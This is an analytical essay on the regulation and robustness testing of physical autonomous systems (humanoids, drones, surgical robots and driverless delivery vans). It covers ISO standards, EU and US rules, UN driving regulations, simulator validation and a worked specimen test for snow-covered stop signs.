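Padding can protect a robot when it falls. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid that fell repeatedly because of slips, obstacles and loss of power. A protective layer reduced the area of its surface under very high pressure (above 10 megapascals) from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres, and the robot kept working. This makes fall tests cheaper. It doesn't establish whether a person underneath would escape injury, which depends on the robot's weight and where it lands.

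### Factories, homes and pavements

A company can usually test a robot in its own factory without a permit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. British employers must also protect people who don't work for them, such as visitors.

Companies often follow international standards to show that they have met these duties. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. The latest edition covers only workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults (ISO, 2025). It adds cybersecurity requirements and a test that measures the maximum force of certain robots. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a robot's application can be shown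 to be safe for work alongside people. An arm that safely hands over foam blocks may be dangerous when it holds a knife. Judging safety by application makes sense for a robot with one job, but a general-purpose robot has no complete list of jobs to check.

ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and ISO's standard for driverless factory trucks excludes machines that must balance, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft. ISO restricts it to workplaces where the public has limited or no access, and excludes hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates. Even after ISO finishes it, companies testing humanoids in homes will need other guidance, most likely from ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, which ISO is also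 revising.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft government plan to write the standards by 2028. They would cover methods for testing robots' capabilities and how well factory humanoids adapt to their surroundings.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that recent delays to EU rules on AI do not affect this date. It also reports that none of five ISO texts meant to cover humanoid and legged robots had been published when a guide reviewed them. The regulation requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks justify it. This is close to a legal requirement for robustness, but manufacturers of humanoids must work out how to test for it without a finished standard.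 The regulation exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but this exemption would not cover a prototype tested in a home.

Delivery robots use public pavements, so cities and states often set the rules. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance let each company test up to three robots, at no more than 3 mph and with a person within 30 feet. A 2020 Pennsylvania law allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds unloaded to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. At that speed, a robot hits with 16 times the energy it would at 3 mph. Because the rules differ between places, a developer can choose to test where they are more lenient.

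Some safety tests are impractical in public places. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes trials of robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass. In all three cases, the organisers considered testing electrical safety but decided it wasn't feasible during the event. They concentrated on the robots' functions and mechanical safety, such as whether a bumper would stop the robot.

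### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world tests from that exemption. A developer can test a robot in a laboratory without considering the Act, but the Act may apply if they test the same robot in an occupied home.

Articles 57 to 59 of the EU AI Act set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer follows an agreed plan to test a system under an authority's supervision. Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The developer must submit a test plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to object, although some countries require explicit approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for another six. Under Article 61, participants must normally give informed consent,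 and they can withdraw at any time.

Article 60 seems to have been written with software decisions in mind. It requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's outputs, but a blow from a robot's arm can't be reversed the way a rejected job application can. It is also unclear who counts as a participant. A family that lends its kitchen for a test would have to consent, but a neighbour who walks in during the test may not legally be a participant.

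Article 60 originally reached few robots, because it covered only a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and education. In July 2026 the EU extended it to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) distinguishes two groups:

| Product | How the amended Act treats real-world tests |
|---|---|
| Medical devices, including surgical robots | Article 60 now applies, alongside the existing rules on clinical studies |
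| Vehicles and aircraft, including many drones | Each country may allow tests, but must first adopt detailed rules and notify the European Commission |

The testing provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. They do not create a Europe-wide permit for the delivery van.

The rules for robots that count as machinery are changing. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that only the Machinery Regulation will contain the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) says the Commission has until August 2028 to write them and warns that standards can't replace legal protection in the meantime. Tests of these robots will probably also depend on national rules, as vehicle tests do.

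The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. To qualify, software must be intended to prevent or reduce danger, and its developer decides what it is intended for. A program that stops a robot when a child comes near would qualify, but software that only automates a task, such as loading the dishwasher, would not. This distinction no longer works when one neural network does both. Its developer might describe the network as a dishwashing tool, even though a failure could injure a child.

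### Drones in fog

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certified pilots fly drones lighter than 55 pounds in most uncontrolled airspace without a permit for each flight. The drone must generally stay within the pilot's sight, below 400 feet and at or below 100 mph, and visibility must be at least three miles. A developer that wants to test a drone's cameras in fog therefore needs a waiver, and must explain in its application how it will keep the flight safe. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days. One waiver can cover many flights, so the developer can apply before the foggy season and test when fog arrives.

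The FAA's flight rules don't apply indoors, so engineers in a large hall can blind a drone's camera, switch off a motor or create gusts with fans without asking the agency. But they can't test a ten-mile delivery there. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to set up test sites for drones, and the ones in Alaska and North Dakota also get plenty of snow. The bans on radio jamming also apply to drone tests.

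Long delivery flights take a drone out of the pilot's sight, which normally requires a waiver or an exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, to replace most of these individual decisions with permits and certificates. The proposal covered drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet and included a permit for flight tests. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards instead of going through the certification process for traditional aircraft. Until a final rule takes effect, developers need individual permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

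### From pig tissue to patients

In most robotic operations, a surgeon controls every movement of the instruments, so robustness means coping with faults such as a delayed signal, a blocked camera or a broken instrument. Engineers cause these faults deliberately in bench tests, then in tests on animal tissue and live animals, where bleeding and breathing make the task harder.

Surgical robots with more autonomy are at an earlier stage of testing. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without human help, succeeding each time. The gallbladders had been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in eight attempts show with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about 31% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

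Before testing a high-risk device on patients, a US company needs an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to respond. An ethics board must also approve the study, and patients must give informed consent. The earliest studies usually involve fewer than 15 patients. Even if 15 operations cause no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 18%, so a larger trial normally follows. Medtronic, for example, tested its Hugo robot on 137 patients before the FDA cleared it for urological operations in December 2025. The FDA doesn't require a human trial for every surgical robot, because a company can sometimes show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale.

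These trials show how a robot performs in normal use. An ethics board is very unlikely to let researchers deliberately smear the camera during an operation, so they rely on bench and animal tests to study deliberate failures, just as the van's developer relies on a track.

### What happens when the software changes every week?

Staged trials expose a few people to a risk before exposing many, and someone outside the company can stop the process between stages. Uber's road tests in Tempe had no outside check of this kind. Staged trials could transfer fairly easily to household robots. A company could start in a mock kitchen, move to the homes of consenting adults with a supervisor present, and include children only after reviewing the results.

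However, the evidence from each stage applies only to the version of the software that the company tested. A developer that updates its robot every week would release about four new versions while the FDA considered one application, and 26 during a six-month test under the AI Act. FDA rules let a company make minor improvements during a trial if it notifies the agency within five working days, but the company needs approval before it makes a significant change to the design.

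A retrained neural network is hard to place in one of those categories, because changing only its training data can shift its behaviour on tasks that engineers didn't intend to alter. Nguyen and colleagues ranked policies before and after further training and found that the first ranking was a poor predictor of the second.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after a late software change got too little scrutiny. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far software called MCAS could move the aircraft's tail to push the nose down, and did not fully inform the FAA. The aircraft had gone through years of supervised tests, but officials had judged parts of it on an outdated description.

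A company could freeze one version of the robot for the trial and keep developing another, so that all the results apply to the same version. But if the company discovers a dangerous fault halfway through, it should repair the robot, even if part of the trial then has to start again.

The FDA offers another solution, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A company can submit a plan that describes future software changes and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release those changes without a new application. This suits a medical program that learns from more scans of the same kind, but it is less suitable for a robot that gains new skills, because the company would have to predict those skills when it wrote the plan.

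Repeated testing would also need a lot of equipment. An automated cell that completes 850 runs a day could test almost two tasks a week against the one-in-1,000 standard. A household robot with 200 tasks would need about 100 cells to retest every task between weekly updates, even if the robot could reset all 200 scenes by itself.

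## What would regulators need in order to permit or require robustness tests?

Regulators can permit a developer to run a robustness test, or they can require one before approving a vehicle. EU law already requires some tests of this kind before driverless vehicles can be approved, and new United Nations (UN) rules extend a similar method to other countries. Regulators call the method "multi-pillar" because it combines several kinds of evidence. Any one of these could fail to reveal the van's trouble with a snow-covered stop sign.

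| Pillar | What the authority learns | How it could miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Which situations the van must handle | Nobody thinks of a covered sign |
| Simulation | How the van behaves in thousands of variations | The simulated snow is unrealistic |
| Track tests | How the real sensors and brakes perform | There are few runs, and perhaps no snow |
| Road tests | How the van copes with ordinary traffic | The van never meets a covered sign |
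| Audit | Whether the company looks for faults and fixes them | A well-run company overlooks this one |
| In-service monitoring | What goes wrong after approval | The public meets the fault first |

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum wrote two versions because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a design before sale. This regulation covers cars, buses, vans and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

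Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that notice. The global version is not directly binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating it into national law and must give a written reason if it can't. The global version therefore gives NHTSA a model for a federal test, which NHTSA would still have to adopt.

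Under the global version, manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, run an internal safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

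Assessors can check the manufacturer's evidence with confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose these tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Assessors would consider the vehicle's operating conditions and the claims in its safety case, and could run the tests in simulation. Under a June amendment to the global version, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the detailed rules for track tests apply only if an assessor runs or requires one. An assessor might therefore confirm a claim about snow in simulation alone.

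### What the EU already tests

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, so it would cover the delivery van. Manufacturers can register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the removal of that limit, but only for cars that park themselves.

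The EU regulation has stricter rules on physical tests than the UN proposals appear to have. Approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, including a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves away. The minimum tests for signs include speed limits, roadworks and junctions, but not stop signs, whether covered or uncovered. The authority can add any scenario within the van's operating conditions.

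The tests must also cover different weather, and the manufacturer must show that the van is safe in any permitted weather they left out. But the manufacturer decides what weather to permit. If it excludes snow, the van must recognise snow and stop safely. A van that looks only for falling snow would carry on driving once the snow had stopped and the road was clear, even though a sign can stay covered for hours afterwards.

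For hardware faults, the authority feeds false signals into individual components and checks how the van responds. The regulation's model report has a heading for single failures but none for combinations. Leaving out combinations keeps the work manageable, since a system with 20 components has 20 single faults and 190 possible pairs, but it also means an approved van may never have been tested with a dirty camera and a faulty radar at the same time.

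After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay. It has a month to report other events, such as driving outside the permitted operating conditions. The manufacturer would have to report within a month that the van had passed a snow-covered stop sign without hitting anything if the permit excluded snow or the event exposed a serious new problem that needed a fix. These rules are stricter than the US crash-reporting order, but they work only if the manufacturer notices that the van missed the sign.

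### Does the cybersecurity rule cover stickers?

UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars and vans in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to identify cyber threats, protect vehicles against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks a sample of those protections on a real vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages, so manufacturers have to consider that someone might spoof a vehicle's position.

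Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so it is harder to apply to a sticker on a road sign, which doesn't act on any such component. It applies more naturally to a laser aimed at the lidar. The EU's driverless-vehicle regulation separately requires manufacturers to analyse intentional tampering and cases where the vehicle interprets its surroundings incorrectly. An assessor could use either requirement to ask about stickers, but neither prescribes a test.

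EU law may become more explicit about robustness. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires future EU vehicle rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include robustness and cybersecurity. Someone would still have to turn those general requirements into tests.

### Checking the simulator

A manufacturer that submits simulated results in the EU must first show that its simulator is credible. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has published technical guidance on this check, and the UN regulation on driver assistance has a similar annex, published by the United Nations. For the snow-covered sign, the assessment would go roughly like this:

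1. **Scope.** The manufacturer states what the simulator is for and where it stops being reliable. It might claim to cover daylight approaches at up to 30 mph with snow on no more than half the sign.
2. **People and versions.** The manufacturer shows that trained staff ran the tests and links every result to a particular version of the simulator.
3. **Data.** It documents the real measurements behind the simulation, such as camera images and lidar scans of snowy signs.
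4. **Verification.** Engineers look for programming and rounding errors. If they halve the simulator's time step, for example, the van's stopping point should hardly move.
5. **Sensitivity.** They vary each input to find the ones that matter most. If wet snow changes the result far more than tyre pressure does, they need better data on wet snow.
6. **Validation.** They run the same scenarios in simulation and reality, then compare measures such as how often the van detected the sign and when it began to brake.
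7. **Uncertainty.** They estimate the remaining error and add a safety margin. If simulated stopping points are usually within 1.5 metres of the real ones, a simulated stop counts as a pass only if the van is at least 1.5 metres short of the line.
8. **Review.** The authority examines the documentation, called a simulation handbook, and may repeat some physical tests.

These steps would catch many of the problems found in published comparisons of simulators with real roads, but the regulation leaves important choices to the manufacturer. It sets no maximum error, so the manufacturer chooses a tolerance and justifies it. The authority also may not overrule the manufacturer's assessment of its own staff's competence.

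The manufacturer may also validate the complete simulator without checking each part, so errors that cancel out can go unnoticed. Suppose the simulated camera detects the sign five metres too early, and the simulated brakes take five metres too many to stop the van. On a dry road the two errors would cancel and the van would stop in the right place, so nobody would have reason to doubt the simulator. On an icy road the braking error would change, and the van would stop in the wrong place. An assessor could prevent this by asking for separate checks of the camera and the brakes.

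### Powers and pass criteria

An EU authority can demand a robustness test before it approves a vehicle but has less control afterwards. Each EU country must test vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations and at least five tests a year. A driverless model limited to 1,500 registrations could easily go untested. NHTSA has less power than EU authorities before sale, because it can't require approval at that stage unless Congress changes the law.

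A required test also needs a pass mark, and existing ones work poorly in bad conditions. When another vehicle cuts in, the EU regulation requires a driverless vehicle to avoid a crash if the time to collision is greater than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking rate (6 m/s² for a van without standing or unbelted passengers), ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. Under the regulation, this applies whatever the environmental conditions. But on packed snow the van may brake at only about 2.5 m/s², and it would then need 3.58 seconds.

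Driving more slowly wouldn't solve this, because the limit falls too. At 30 km/h the van must cope with 0.94 seconds but would need 1.92. Taken literally, the rule can't be met on packed snow by braking alone. Manufacturers may depart from it if they document their reasons and show that the vehicle is still safe, so in practice the authority has to decide case by case what is good enough in snow.

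The regulation's suggested overall safety target, no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, is just as hard to use. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that a system meets it would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for a fleet of 1,500 vans each working 2,400 hours a year.

Rules for self-parking cars have a different weakness, because they let the manufacturer specify the test object. The European Commission defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, so a car that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass a test with a larger child. The authority sets the pass criteria and places the object behind bends and on ramps. The regulator should also choose the object, because the test is meant to find out what the car misses.

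### Places, permission and insurance

The EU regulation allows approval tests on public roads only if they pose no risk to other road users. This rules out deliberately causing most failures there, so authorities need closed sites with surfaces that have the same grip as the roads where the vehicle will drive. Governments could pay for a few shared sites with fog chambers and winter surfaces. They could also reserve test days at short notice when it snows, which is expensive under commercial booking rules.

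Some tests need a real street, such as checking whether the van confuses a covered sign with the shop signs behind it. A legislature could let the local road authority approve altering a sign on a closed street for one day, provided the tester posts a guard and restores the sign afterwards. Radio tests need tighter limits because the signals can travel well beyond the closed street. A shielded hall large enough for a moving van would let developers test against false satellite signals all year, instead of only during one week a year on a Norwegian island.

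Testers also need insurance that covers planned failures. The European guide by Gheraibia and colleagues lists insurance as a condition for any trial but reports few common requirements across the EU. Liability policies commonly exclude damage that the policyholder expected or intended, and an insurer could argue that this exclusion applies to a test designed to make a vehicle fail. A regulator could avoid the dispute by requiring the insurance to cover such tests.

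### People and vehicles

EU assessors must know the main standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without a fault, and be able to connect them with cybersecurity. The regulation doesn't require expertise in statistics or in testing neural networks, though an assessor needs both to spot a biased sample or a simulator that doesn't include snow. The qualifications of authorities and testing bodies were also among the unresolved issues at a UN workshop on replacing more physical tests with virtual ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

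Because robotaxi companies don't sell their cars, a regulator would need the power to borrow one. It would also need a way to feed test data into the car's software and read the software's decisions. Without that access, it could find out that the car missed a sign but not why. An official could choose the car at random from the working fleet, so that the company couldn't prepare one specially for the test.

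Independent testers need legal protection more than new powers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Their proposal was meant for chatbots and similar systems, but Tesla made a comparable promise to car researchers in 2018. A law would protect researchers better, because a company can withdraw a promise after an embarrassing result. The law should protect only tests on private ground or closed roads, since covering a stop sign on an open street is dangerous even when done in good faith.

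### What should trigger a retest?

EU manufacturers must label the software that matters for approval and notify the authority of any change to the sensors. Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, the manufacturer first judges whether an update affects the approval. That is reasonable for a new radio menu but risky for a retrained neural network, whose behavior can change in ways its developer didn't intend.

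A workable rule could base the required tests on what the developer changed. A new camera or a retrained perception network would require a full set of track tests. Other changes to the driving software would require simulation and a short random check on the track. Developers could release urgent safety fixes at once, with the same checks afterwards.

### A specimen authorisation

Suppose the developer claims that when snow covers up to half of a stop sign, its van fails to stop in fewer than 1% of approaches at up to 30 mph. The regulator could authorise the following test, with the sign removed from the van's digital map.

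| Stage | What happens | Approaches | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Snow pattern, light, speed and grip vary at random | 2,995 | The authority accepts the explanation of every failure |
| Supervised drives | A human drives past real snowy signs while the software only observes | 59 | The simulator predicted when the software would detect the sign, within the agreed margin |
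| Track, 10 mph | Artificial snow on the sign | 29 | No failures |
| Track, 20 mph | The same | 59 | No failures |
| Track, 30 mph | The same | 299 | No failures |
| Track, no sign | The van has priority at the junction | 29 | No unnecessary stops |
| Winter site, up to 30 mph | Real snow on the sign and road | 29 | No failures |

At 30 seconds a run, one computer would finish the simulations in about 25 hours. The supervised drives can take place on public roads and supply the real data needed to check the simulator. The slow track stages limit the danger while the failure rate is still uncertain. If no failures occur, these stages show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% at 10 mph and below 5% at 20 mph. The 299 runs at 30 mph support the developer's 1% claim.

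Officials would publish the range of snow patterns in advance and draw a new pattern at random for each run, as in the federal test suggested earlier.

The safety driver should not brake just because the van is late in braking, or nobody would learn whether it would have stopped, so the crew has to keep the road beyond the stop line empty. At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 20 metres, then needs another 15 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², or 36 metres on packed snow. The empty stretch should therefore be at least 35 metres long on the track and 56 metres at the winter site. Any cross traffic should be soft targets.

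The crew would halt the test if a person entered the closed area, the van left its lane, or the emergency stop or the recording equipment failed. If the van missed a sign, the stage would end. The developer could repair the software, but it would have to return to simulation and be tested on newly drawn patterns.

Requiring a perfect record would reject some good vans. A van that fails once in 1,000 approaches would have only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure (0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74). The regulator could instead require 473 runs and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence in the 1% claim. The same van would then pass 92% of the time, but the test would take about 35 more hours on the track.

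The developer has to choose between these options before the test starts. If it could start with 299 runs and extend the test to 473 after a single failure, a van that really fails in 1% of approaches would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The developer would report any injury or loss of control within 24 hours and the full results within 30 days, the same deadlines as in Britain's driverless pilots. The report would give the software version, every pattern drawn, every failure and every intervention. It should also identify which parts of each test were real rather than simulated, because labels such as "vehicle in the loop" don't specify this on their own. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* offers a suitable six-part checklist: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer running the software.

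The regulator could instead test stickers by giving an independent team ten days to find a pattern that makes the van miss the sign. If the team succeeded, the developer would have a fault to fix. If it failed, the regulator would know only that this team couldn't find such a pattern in ten days.

### Can developers train for the test?

Companies have designed products around fixed tests before. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a laboratory emissions test and cut their pollution only during the test. A developer who repeatedly trains a neural network on the official scenarios can also produce a system that performs well only in those scenarios, even without intending to cheat.

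Random variation makes this much harder. The University of Michigan's Mcity Safety Assessment Program, which Liu, Wang and colleagues used to test Autoware, has two tests. The driver licensing test covers known types of situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, but varies the details. The driving intelligence test uses the occasionally hostile traffic described earlier, so the developer can't rehearse a particular encounter. A developer can still train for the whole published range, but for snow-covered signs that is largely what the regulator wants.

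Some oppose keeping the exact test cases secret. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed that assessors who want extra scenarios under the UN rules should tell the manufacturer and request more evidence under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a safety case and protects manufacturers from arbitrary tests, but it is a poor test of whether a vehicle can handle a surprise. Officials could instead disclose the range of scenarios before the test and the exact cases afterwards, so that the manufacturer can repeat any run it disputes.

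### Would published failures help attackers?

Published test results could help people cause failures deliberately. If a report shows that a white patch over two particular letters keeps an autonomous van from detecting a stop sign, someone could make the same patch out of tape. But keeping all failures secret would leave passengers, cities and other developers unaware of a danger that snow can also cause.

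The regulator could publish the failure rate for each condition immediately and withhold the exact patterns until the developer has fixed the fault. Software-security researchers often give companies about 90 days before publishing details. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication indefinitely and would have less reason to fix the fault quickly. If the fault remains after the deadline, the regulator should restrict the van's operation before releasing the patterns.

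### Who can afford the tests?

The four track stages take 416 runs. At 12 minutes each, the runs would take 11 days at Mcity and cost about $95,000 in track fees, or roughly half that for a start-up. The winter site, crew and equipment would cost extra. The full track fee works out to $63 a van for a company with 1,500 vans, but over $9,500 a van for a company with ten. Fifty tests of this size would cost nearly $5 million in track fees alone, which a large robotaxi company could pay but many start-ups could not.

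Regulators could reduce the disadvantage by subsidising track time and sharing scenarios and recordings of real snow. They could also require more testing as the number of vehicles on the road grows. Ten vans meet far fewer covered signs than 1,500 vans, so a regulator could accept the 59-run standard for a small pilot and require 299 runs before the fleet grows. The pilot should still keep a safety driver or a low speed limit, because each of the ten vans endangers a pedestrian in front of it as much as a larger company's van would.

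Regulators could not demand a test like this for every hazard, even from a large company. They would have to read the safety case, find the claims with the weakest evidence and the worst consequences if false, and reserve track tests for those.
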